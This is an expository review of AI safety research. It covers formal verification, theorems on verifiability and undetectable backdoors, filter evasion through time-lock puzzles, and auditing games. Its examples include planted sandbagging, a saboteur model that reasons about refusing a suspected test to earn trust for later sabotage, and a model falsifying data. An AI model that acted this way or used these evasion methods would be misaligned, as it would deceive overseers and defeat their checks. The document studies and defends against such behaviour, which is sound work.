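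Suppose an AI system manages an electricity grid during a shortage and must cut off one of two districts. If harm is measured against a default of a normal day, cutting off the east harms the people there, because they end up worse off than the default and would have had a normal day if the system had cut off the west. Cutting off the west would harm the people there in the same way, so a specification that forbids all harm forbids both options. But if the default during a shortage is a day without power, neither option counts as harm. Whether the system can be proved to meet the specification therefore depends on the choice of default, which is a judgement about what people are entitled to expect.

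An approximate definition of harm may not be good enough. A measurable proxy can track harm well in ordinary situations but fail when a capable system optimises against it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. More capable systems therefore need more accurate specifications.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a specification can mark out a region that is safe by a wide margin and let the system pursue its task inside it, without capturing everything people value. It also argues that AI tools can search for surprising cases that a draft specification gets wrong, and that outsiders can read the specification and object because it is explicit. The essay adds that most other approaches to AI safety face the same gap between what people mean and what they specify. This is a fair defence of the research programme, but it does not help someone decide whether a particular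 specification is good enough to rely on.

Writing specifications can be slow even when everybody agrees on what they should mean. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to check a difficult modern theorem in Lean, a team of expert mathematicians spent a month translating just the statement of the key intermediate theorem.

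### What cheaper proofs change

For a long time, the most practical objection to formal verification was that it took too much work. Published projects often needed three to ten lines of proof per line of code, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, and large ones took experts years. In *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) interviewed 30 practitioners from industry and universities about what helps verification projects succeed and what prevents wider use. They report that the technique has succeeded in selected projects but has not become mainstream. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it is uncommon even among engineers who work on medical devices and aircraft.

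AI has since sharply reduced the work of proving such claims, and AI systems now write long machine-checked proofs about software as well as mathematics. ARIA's 2026 call for cybersecurity projects is based on the premise that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI" (quoted in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, 2026). One funded project, Keystone, is building verified software for running large language models. This software must, among other things, keep different customers' queries separate when they share a processor.

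This weakens any objection that depended on the labour of writing proofs. If a verified component takes little more work to produce than an unverified one, there is less reason to reserve the method for operating-system kernels and cryptography. Dickson's main objections, however, concerned modelling and specification. Dickson expected AI to help with theorem proving, but thought that these earlier steps posed the greatest difficulties and that AI capable of solving them might arrive too late to be useful.

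*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* was more hopeful that AI would also help with world models and specifications, by suggesting parts of a model, finding contradictions and extracting hypotheses from the scientific literature. AI systems can draft both, but no proof checker can confirm that a world model is true or that a specification means what people intended.

Hatfield-Dodds has another objection, which would remain even if proofs were easy to produce. Hatfield-Dodds does not expect verified software, which some people hope could replace general-purpose AI, to outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Limiting AI to being a tool would not be stable either, because anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best action and sending the answer to a robot. Developers who want that agent also have a reason to skip the gate,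 especially if the gate refuses many useful actions.

### How ARIA's programme changed

In its first thesis for Safeguarded AI, published in early 2024, ARIA set out to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA originally hoped that success would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a gatekeeper.

The programme changed course in November 2025. Dalrymple, then its director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. ARIA had been about to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper workflow. Dalrymple now expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway, and ARIA cancelled the selection shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple's leading idea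 for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure.

Nora Ammann, the current director, set out the new plan in May 2026. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann also writes that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

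The new goal is more achievable, partly because it depends less on world models. A firewall's specification concerns messages between computers, which engineers can describe exactly. Verified infrastructure would also help against an AI system whose developer never agreed to use a gate. But it would give no assurance about the AI system itself, such as whether it reports research results honestly or gives sound advice.

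Ammann expects the hard part of verification to shift as AI takes over the proofs. In the words of the thesis, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme is therefore funding tools that show human reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. It is also looking for fair ways to decide which risks are acceptable, since every specification contains such decisions. Dickson asked how an outsider can tell that a proof belongs to the machine in front of them and not to another, which is also an open problem. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggested cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware.

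Ammann also says that the benefit of AI assistance depends on how aligned and reliable the assistants are. This qualifies the premise that speed does not require trust. An untrustworthy assistant can do little damage by writing proofs, but if it drafts the specification, it could leave out one dangerous case, and every later proof would still pass. For this reason, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* opposes fully automating the world model and wants human experts to be able to audit all of it. Experts will struggle to keep up with these audits, because AI systems can write specifications much faster than experts can read them.

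## Theorems about what cannot be verified or tested

A gate that requires a proof for every action will block some safe actions, because nobody found a proof in time or none exists. Some researchers argue further that mathematics rules out verifying the safety of any sufficiently general AI system. Others have proved that testers can miss a deliberately hidden fault no matter how long they search. The theorems about verification and testing rule out less than their titles suggest.

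### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop, a question known as the halting problem. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to every property that depends only on what a program computes and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has such a property. One example is never printing a recipe for nerve gas. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than a million lines, which a computer can check by counting.

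The proof shows that a perfect safety checker could solve the halting problem. Suppose someone wants to use the checker to find out whether program X stops on input *w*. They write a new program that first runs X on *w*, without showing the output, and then prints the recipe. The new program prints the recipe if X stops and is harmless otherwise, so the checker's verdict on it reveals whether X stops on *w*. Since no algorithm can do that for every X and *w*, the perfect checker cannot exist.

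The argument rules out only a checker that answers correctly for every program. A checker that sometimes answers "don't know" is still possible, and a person can still prove that one particular program is safe. For example, if a program's last step replaces any result above 1 with 1 and any result below 0 with 0, it is easy to prove that any number it outputs will be between 0 and 1, however complicated the earlier steps are.

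### Systems built to be provable

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) accepts Rice's theorem and bases its proposal on this gap. Engineers would start with components proved safe, combine them only in ways that preserve that property, and require every system to stop after a limited number of steps. A simple neural network already stops, because each layer performs a fixed amount of arithmetic. If its input has *L* bits, someone could in principle run all 2^*L* inputs and inspect every output, so an algorithm can decide whether the network is safe. This is practical only for the smallest inputs, since even the 54 input bits of Dijkstra's multiplier were too many to test exhaustively.

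An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), describes a less demanding method. A judge program replaces any output it rejects with a harmless default, so the combined system always satisfies the judge. This can fail when someone runs the network in a loop as an agent, because the loop may never end and the judge was written for single outputs. A counter that stops the agent after a set number of steps makes the question decidable again. Melo and colleagues stress that a decidable question does not guarantee an aligned system, since the algorithm may well find the system unsafe. They also assume somebody has already written the judge, so the problem of defining harm remains.

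Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, grants that an algorithm can check any one fixed, finite system, but raises two objections. The first is that the check can require too much computation. Chess has finitely many positions, roughly 10⁴⁴ by Gumbau Mezquita's figure, so perfect play is computable, yet no computer could work through them all. Checking a finite AI system is similarly intractable in the worst case.

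The second objection relies on Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. So no algorithm can decide, for every safety property, whether it holds across all possible finite hardware configurations. Gumbau Mezquita thinks an AGI needs a guarantee this broad because the system might modify itself into any of those configurations.

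The first objection is sound, because exhaustive checking takes too much computation to rely on. The second, like Rice's theorem, does not rule out proofs of particular statements, even ones about infinitely many finite cases. The proof of binary search, for instance, covers sorted lists of every length. A system that modifies itself on fixed hardware also stays within the finite case, because it only changes the contents of its memory, and a fixed memory has a finite number of possible contents. Trakhtenbrot's theorem becomes relevant when a system can add hardware without limit.

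### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita also proves a theorem about self-modification. Suppose a rule turns each program into its successor, and turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Under some technical conditions, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the next change will preserve its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem again, because keeping the same safety status through the next change is a property that some programs have and others lack.

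Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate of safety. This is too strong. Suppose a system may rewrite any part of itself except the final step, which keeps its output between 0 and 1. It can keep changing what it computes forever, and one short proof shows that the output of every version stays in that range.

Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem no longer applies if the permitted changes are restricted, though the system then loses some capacity for self-improvement. Another option is to make the system pause and prove each new version safe before running it. It would then have to forgo any improvement it could not prove safe, even one that was in fact safe. There is still dispute over how much ability a system loses under such restrictions and whether it still counts as general. No theorem about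 computability answers either question. A system that can change everything except the safety check might lose very little, or the check might block most of the changes its developers want.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that using a second AI system to supervise the first does not help, because a supervisor able to understand a general system must be just as general and therefore just as hard to verify. The objection is fair for supervisors that have to work out for themselves what the other system will do. It does not apply to a proof checker, which can be small and fixed because the supervised system has to supply the proof.

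### A question that a safe system cannot answer

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. The result depends on their definitions:

- A system is **safe** if it never makes a false claim, although it may answer "don't know".
- It is **trusted** if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an **AGI** if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

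In the simplest version of the proof, an AI system A is used to determine whether programs always stop. A program G runs A to check whether G itself always stops. If A outputs yes, G runs forever, and otherwise G stops immediately. If A is safe, meaning that it never gives a false answer, it cannot output yes, because G would then run forever. G therefore stops. Anyone who assumes that A is safe can prove this by the same reasoning, so people can solve a problem that A cannot.

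The result still holds when the question is restricted to a finite time. For any limit of *T* steps, there is a program that provably does not stop within *T* steps, but a safe system has to answer "don't know" unless it runs for almost *T* steps. The result also holds when some error is allowed. Panigrahy and Sharan consider systems that give probabilities and only need to be within 25 percentage points of the truth. For any such system that always finishes, there is a program that stops with at least 99% probability, but the system must abstain on it.

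These failures are harmless in themselves, since "don't know" is the right answer to a question designed to make any other answer wrong. A different AI system could answer the question about A, although someone could then write a new program to defeat that system. Panigrahy and Sharan say that a safe and trusted system might still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and that under looser definitions a system might have all three properties. They also speculate that questions that depend on a system's own answer may come up in practice once systems are general enough. The theorem is a good reason to let a verifier abstain, but not a reason to think that a useful system must be unsafe.

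### Backdoors that testing cannot find

The limits on testing come instead from cryptography. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding loan applications. The company wants to sell approvals on the side, so it plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's decision by slightly altering an application.

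A crude backdoor would approve any application that ends in a secret 64-bit number. There are 2⁶⁴ such numbers, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so if the bank tried a trillion random endings, its chance of hitting the right one would be about 5 in 100 million. At a million tests per second, trying half of the possible endings would take about 290,000 years. A cleverer search would do no better, because every wrong guess produces the same decision as a clean model would and so gives no hint about where to look next.

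In this version, the secret number is stored in the model, where an inspector might find it, and a customer who buys the number can pass it on. Goldwasser and colleagues solve both problems with digital signatures. Only the holder of a private key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The backdoored model treats part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the backdoor activates. The model contains only the public key, which cannot be used to sign, and a signature for one application does not work on another.

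Such a backdoor can be added to any model. The proof assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. Without the private key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. More training may not remove the backdoor, because the company can build the network so that gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves it unchanged.

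The theorem assumes that somebody plants the backdoor on purpose, so it does not imply that ordinary models have one. But a superhuman AI system that helped train its successor would be in the company's position, and its overseers would be in the bank's.

### When the tester can read the weights

The result on digital signatures applies to black-box testing, in which the tester chooses inputs and sees outputs. A tester with white-box access can also read the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and might notice that part of the network checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check.

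The paper also proves a separate white-box result, but for much simpler networks with a single hidden layer of random features. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, no efficient algorithm can tell the resulting network from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and training data. This backdoor is easier to copy than the signature version, because anyone who sees one altered input next to the original can work out the key.

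Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out another weakness of the lattice construction. People without the key can find stronger attacks than the backdoor offers. They extend white-box undetectability to deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, small changes in the input to the later layers must cause neither very large nor very small changes in the output, and the network's inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. The key is a secret change that can be made to any input with almost no effect on the output. In a demonstration, altering a picture of an ankle boot this way changed the network's output much less than switching to another boot picture did.

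Even with unlimited computing power, an inspector could not reliably tell these backdoored networks from honest ones, because honest networks of this kind have the same weak points. The malicious trainer differs from an honest one only in knowing where one of those weak points is. The theorem does not cover language models as they stand, because the first layer of a language model is usually trained. It does show that full access to a network's weights is not always enough to find a backdoor.

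An attacker who can only tamper with training data is in a weaker position. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attackers who plant a secret rule only through the labels on training examples. If those examples are enough to teach the model the rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training procedure. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

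Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. One rule depended on the number at a single secret position. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacked models followed this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. A harder rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, and both the models and the defender stayed at around 50%, no better than guessing. However, the defender needs examples of inputs that do and do not set off the backdoor, so the method is of little help to testers who have never seen it fire and do not know whether it exists.

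The obvious remedy for the other attacks is to control how the model is trained. The bank could supply the random numbers and require a cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed algorithm with them. Goldwasser and colleagues note that such proofs take far more computation than the training itself. The method also suits a client who is only buying computing power, but is much harder to apply when the client relies on the company's expertise to decide how to train the model.

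### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, and compares this to washing your hands without first looking for germs. Suppose a program is meant to add and subtract numbers on a clock face with *n* positions, but it gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, the defender picks a random number *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then asks it to add the two results, so that *u* cancels out. Each of the three answers is wrong about 15% of the time, so the total is right at least 55% of the time on average. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, even though the defender never learns which inputs were bad.

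The trick works because addition has a structure that lets the defender replace one question with several random ones. The paper proves similar results for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other simple functions. Nobody knows of such a structure for a question like "is this research plan safe?", so the method is not yet a defence for the systems that matter most here. The 2022 paper itself suggested adding random noise to each input and averaging the results. This removes backdoors that depend on small changes, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that needs a larger change.

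A defender could also try to recognise the trigger when someone uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game in which the attacker must be able to insert a backdoor for a randomly chosen trigger. The defender uses samples of the model's ordinary behaviour to predict its output on the current input. A backdoored model behaves normally almost everywhere, so the input is suspicious if the prediction disagrees with the actual output. This defence is efficient whenever the model belongs to an efficiently learnable class of functions. Under strong cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for all programs of reasonable size. Defence can still be easier than learning, as it is for decision trees, which classify inputs through a series of simple questions.

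### What filters can miss

Many developers also put filters around a model to block dangerous prompts and outputs. The judge in Melo and colleagues' design is an output filter, and it guarantees safety only if it can recognise harm. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that recognising harm can be infeasible.

Their main theorem is about prompt filters that run much faster than the model they protect. It uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. An attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle and encodes the puzzle in the arbitrary word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. If the puzzle takes a minute to solve, a model that spends a minute on it will find the request, but a filter with only a second cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. A second theorem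 shows that a malicious model can produce harmful outputs that no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

Ball and colleagues conclude that safety cannot come from filters outside the model, but they prove only that some models defeat every such filter. They acknowledge that the model in the main theorem is contrived, because it must be built to decode and obey hidden puzzles. They also choose what counts as harmful as part of proving the output theorem. The main theorem would not apply if a developer made the filter as powerful as the model, but the developer would then need some reason to trust the filter.

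Experiments on ordinary models are consistent with the narrower claim. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) tested several combinations of models and filters, allowing between 1 and 64 interactions with the model per prompt. The rate of harmful outputs fell as the number of interactions allowed rose to 16, then levelled off above zero. The plateau might reflect a basic limit, or only the weaknesses of those filters.

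The main theorem also requires the filter to let through nearly all innocent prompts. A gate that blocks anything that lacks a proof of safety is not guaranteed to do this, so the theorem does not rule it out.

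## Adversarial simulation: experiments with optimisers trying to defeat the proposal

The theorems about backdoors and filters establish what some attacker could do to some model, but not how often an attacker would get past a particular set of safeguards. Measuring that requires attacking the safeguards and counting the successes.

AI companies already search for prompts that make their models misbehave. An adversarial simulation of a safety proposal tests the whole system of people, tools and procedures meant to catch misbehaviour. Experimenters test whether an adversary, usually an AI model, can do something harmful that its overseers approve.

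### How an experiment works

Suppose a company wants an AI system to write code for its datacentre. Human reviewers, assisted by a second AI model, will accept or reject each change. The company worries that the system could slip in a security hole that the reviewers miss.

The experimenters first fix the protocol, including who reviews the code, with what tools and for how long. They then train a copy of the system to defeat it. The copy earns a reward only when its code does a specified kind of harm and the reviewers accept it. Training reinforces whatever worked, so the copy adapts to these reviewers' habits. At the end, the experimenters count how often the reviewers accepted harmful code.

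The experimenters cannot leave this count to the reviewers, whose judgement is being tested, so they need information that the reviewers lack. One option is to choose a harm that is obvious afterwards, such as the deletion of a certain file from a server that is off limits to the system. The deletion stands in for harms that would leave no visible trace, like copying secrets. This is reasonable because in both cases the hard part is gaining control of the server without alerting anyone. If a well-trained adversary cannot do that to delete a file, it probably cannot do it to steal secrets either.

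The result applies only to one system, one set of reviewers and one kind of work. The company would have to repeat the experiment for its next model, or before using the same model for a different kind of work, such as drafting contracts. But the experiment tests the system the company is about to deploy, so the company does not have to extrapolate from a weaker one.

But the copy might not do its best, because exploration hacking is as much a problem here as in debate. Supporters reply that a model would need unusual skill to steer its own training. They expect it to acquire easier, related skills first, such as predicting how training on one example would change it, and developers can test for those. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about the order in which abilities appear.

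Collusion is harder to handle. If the reviewers' AI assistant is untrustworthy, the experimenters have to let the adversary control both models. Attempts to write a formal scoring rule for such a test have run into counterexamples.

### Judging answers that overseers cannot check

Sabotage through subtly bad research advice leaves no sign comparable to a deleted file. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used a design called sandwiching, which they credit to the researcher Ajeya Cotra. It suits tasks that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people work with the model and try to get correct answers without expert help. Experts then mark the answers, and the researchers use the marks to improve the method and try again. The ordinary participants stand in for future overseers, who will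 not have the ground truth that the experts supply.

In the first experiment, the participants simply chatted with an unreliable language model. They did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they had without it. This is encouraging, but the model was not trying to mislead anyone. To turn sandwiching into an adversarial simulation, experimenters would have to train the model to lead participants to wrong answers.

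Experimenters can use historical outcomes in place of the experts. To test oversight of political forecasts, they can pick a past crisis and give the overseers only documents from before a certain date. They then score the forecasts that the overseers approved against what happened.

Experimenters can also test overseers without ground truth by training two copies of a model to win approval for contradictory answers. If both succeed, the overseers must have approved at least one wrong answer. If they never both succeed, the overseers may still be accepting the same wrong answer every time. The paired claims that Gorbett and colleagues used to catch AI judges in contradictions can also miss such consistent errors.

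Experimenters can also build weaknesses into the overseer on purpose. *Evaluating oversight robustness with incentivized reward* describes a small experiment based on the word game Codenames, using simulated overseers with various known flaws. Oversight techniques designed to help weak overseers fully compensated for several of these flaws, but required more computation. Experimenters always know the right answer in such a game, but they don't know real overseers' flaws in advance.

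All of these substitutes rely on tasks that somebody can mark. No human expert is more capable than a superhuman system, so overseers who succeed on the markable tasks still need a reason to think that the tasks nobody can mark are similar.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, a red team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and a blue team that has not seen the training tries to find it. Because the red team knows the flaw, it can check whether the blue team succeeded. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic proposed these games in 2025 to learn how much an alignment audit (a search for unwanted tendencies in a model) would miss. They challenged human research teams to uncover a secret goal in a model.

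Human auditors are hard to use in these experiments because they can play each game only once before they know the answer, and there are too few experts for reliable statistics. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore introduced AI agents that can play the same game many times from the same starting point. One agent could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal workings. It found the secret goal in 13% of attempts, and tended to fixate on its early guesses. When another program ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Searching the training data and examining the model's internals were both key to finding the goal, and neither is possible for an auditor who can only chat with the model.

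Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so the figures may overstate how well they perform. A different agent, which holds hundreds of conversations at once, found seven of ten planted behaviours in other test models, but a person then had to read many suspicious transcripts.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger set of targets. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret geopolitical loyalty. Each behaviour appears in four versions, because the researchers planted it with either example conversations or invented documents that describe the model as behaving that way, and then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. An AI auditor investigated each model and succeeded if at least one of its ten guesses about the behaviour was right.

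With chat alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best added tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a second AI model wrote many varied prompts, which the target continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Most of the gain came from models trained on documents, where the auditor succeeded in 83% to 87% of runs. The gain was modest on models trained on conversations, and it largely disappeared when the researchers had used the tougher of the two methods to keep models from confessing.

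The 14 behaviours were the same in every version, so the chance of finding a flaw depended heavily on how it got into the model. This is a serious problem for quoting a detection rate, because nobody knows which kind of planted flaw, if either, resembles one that arises by accident.

The choice of method also affected which flaws the auditor found. With chat alone, it found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and a tendency to defer to users in only 17. When it could also read transcripts from Petri, a program that generates test conversations, the figures were 37 and 41. Some tools that produced good evidence on their own did not help the auditor, because it underused them, could not separate the evidence from noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion. Testers therefore have to validate the auditor using a tool as well as the tool itself.

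**Models that underperform on purpose.** *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which the blue team did much worse. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute ran it with colleagues from FAR.AI and Anthropic. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. The red team trained five models, and two of them did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the referee confirm that the ability was still there, and the rules required it to raise the score on at least one test by at least 10 percentage points. The other three were harmless, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as using double negatives, to attract suspicion.

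To win, the blue team had to be at least 90% confident about each sandbagger and no more than 50% confident that any harmless model was one. It also had to present evidence that the referee could follow. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and misclassifying all three harmless models. In the second phase it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but still got only two of the five right, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from coin flips.

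In the experiment, training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbaggers on that test. The same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so it could not reliably detect sandbagging, but a developer does not need to know whether a model was sandbagging to measure its true ability. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-controlled models may be easier to restore than models that underperform because of their own goals.

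In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to conceal the sabotage, and added two harmless models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts for each model. Using these transcripts, a human auditor correctly identified all five models within two hours.

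The agent would have failed on its own, because its summary and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The other two had clearly incriminating transcripts, including statements of their intent, but these got lost among thousands of others. All five models behaved erratically more often than the company's released models, so their average scores hardly differed. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts one at a time.

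Taylor and colleagues' blue team lost after 240 person-hours of work, while Treutlein and colleagues' auditor won in two hours. The two games involved different flaws, and only in Taylor and colleagues' game was a red team doing everything the rules allowed to fool the auditors. The results therefore reflect the red teams as much as the auditors.

### How oversight scales with the ability gap

Auditing games usually test one pairing of adversary and overseer. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) paired many models of different ability in four games where one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to maintain it. They wanted to see how an overseer's chance of winning changes as the adversary gets stronger.

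The researchers gave each model two ratings per game, one as overseer and one as adversary, using the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is *G* and the adversary's is *H*, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning, and an overseer rated 400 points below its opponent has about a 9% chance. The researchers then plotted these ratings against a measure of general ability, scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of different chatbots. A line fitted through the points shows how much an increase in general ability improves a model's play in each role.

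The fitted lines can also be used to estimate the success rate of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed. Suppose one point of general ability adds one point to either role's rating, and the game favours the overseer by 400 points when both sides have the same general ability. An overseer facing an adversary 400 points more able then has a 50% chance of success. If it instead oversees a model 200 points above it, which goes on to oversee the final one, each step succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. Three equal steps would be slightly worse, at 56%.

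The extra step helps only because the game favours the overseer. If the game favours neither side, a single step across the 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time and two steps only 6%, because the overseer is likely to lose at every step.

Engels and colleagues chose the best number of steps for each of their games and estimated the overall success rate for a gap of 400 points in general ability:

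| Game | Overseer's task | What greater general ability does | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify the one secret killer among them | Helps both sides, the villagers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the correct side after three rounds | Helps the judge, with little effect on the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer must spot a fault hidden in a program | Helps both sides, the attacker more | 10.0% |
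| Wargames | A monitor must stop a fictional AI system from escaping | Helps the monitor, with little effect on the escaping system | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is the highest estimate, but it is barely better than guessing, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. In the other games, random play almost never wins. The estimates generally fall further as the gap widens.

These percentages are predictions from the fitted lines, and nobody ran the chains of overseers they describe. They assume the lines continue and each step's outcome is independent of the others. The games are also imperfect. In Wargames, another language model narrates the story and decides whether the system escaped, so the result depends on which plots that model judges plausible. In Backdoor Code, the more able attackers wrote more working backdoors, but those backdoors were no more likely to fool the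 reviewer, so the attackers' improvement came from better programming rather than better deception.

The adversaries were also prompted rather than trained to win. Training might have made them considerably stronger, but the researchers could not train many of the models because they were proprietary. The approach is more valuable than the particular numbers because it measures how quickly each side improves as models become more capable. If the adversary improves faster, a proposal that works today will fail at some level of ability.

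### Stronger adversaries and natural flaws

A failed attack shows only that one particular adversary did not find a way to defeat the proposal, as Taylor and colleagues' practice game demonstrates. The red team made only a token effort, and simple methods mostly worked on its models. The same methods then failed in the real game, although the blue team had four times as long for the first phase. Judging by the practice game alone would have led to too much confidence in these methods.

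Testing each new system with a copy of itself as the adversary reduces this problem, because the adversary then has the same abilities as the system the company is about to deploy, even if both are superhuman. But the people who design the test must also be able to recognise when the copy succeeds and tell whether it is trying, and both get harder as the system gets more capable.

Supporters of these experiments argue that thinking of a way to deceive someone is easier than carrying it out. Human testers can therefore list strategies that no current model could carry out, and build tests that make them easier. For instance, they can give a model the overseer's checklist instead of waiting for a model that can work it out. This probably covers many strategies, but not those that never occur to the testers, like the grandmaster's moves in Dalrymple and colleagues' comparison with chess.

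Another problem is that planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than accidental ones, so there is no simple way to correct for the difference. A red team usually trains a model to show one definite behaviour, which is easier to find than an accidental flaw that may be vaguer or appear only in rare circumstances. But a red team can also train a model specifically to fool auditors, which ordinary training would not do on purpose. Taylor and colleagues think real sandbaggers could be easier to catch than theirs, because they may reason about their strategy in writing, or harder, because they may adapt when somebody tries to draw out their abilities.

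### Evaluation awareness

Even a well-matched adversary and a realistic flaw give misleading results if the model recognises the test. In a staged scenario, an employee pressed one of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteur models to release another AI model outside the company without authorisation. The saboteur refused, but in its written reasoning it considered that the request might be a test, and that refusing could earn it trust and more freedom for sabotage later. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour.

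Developers' reports on a model's abilities and safety, called system cards, include measurements of its awareness of being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results from tests for deception and sabotage by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. At the second-highest level of reasoning effort, Astra mentioned being under evaluation in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest level, it did so in 50.6%. Astra misbehaved very rarely in some of the tests. It falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for the intermediate model GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo considers the low rates weak evidence about Astra's alignment because Astra often showed awareness of being tested and Apollo had only three days for testing.

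*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside organisation declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

A model can also be aware that it is being tested without saying so. To look for this, Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and had a judge model score each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, against 36%, 35% and 32% for three other recent Anthropic models. cheema complains that the system card gives little idea of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that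 information, readers cannot tell how far to discount the audit's other results.

A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour because of it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which the awareness that models expressed had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites a 2025 study of 25 models, only five of which had compliance rates that differed by more than one percentage point between contexts.

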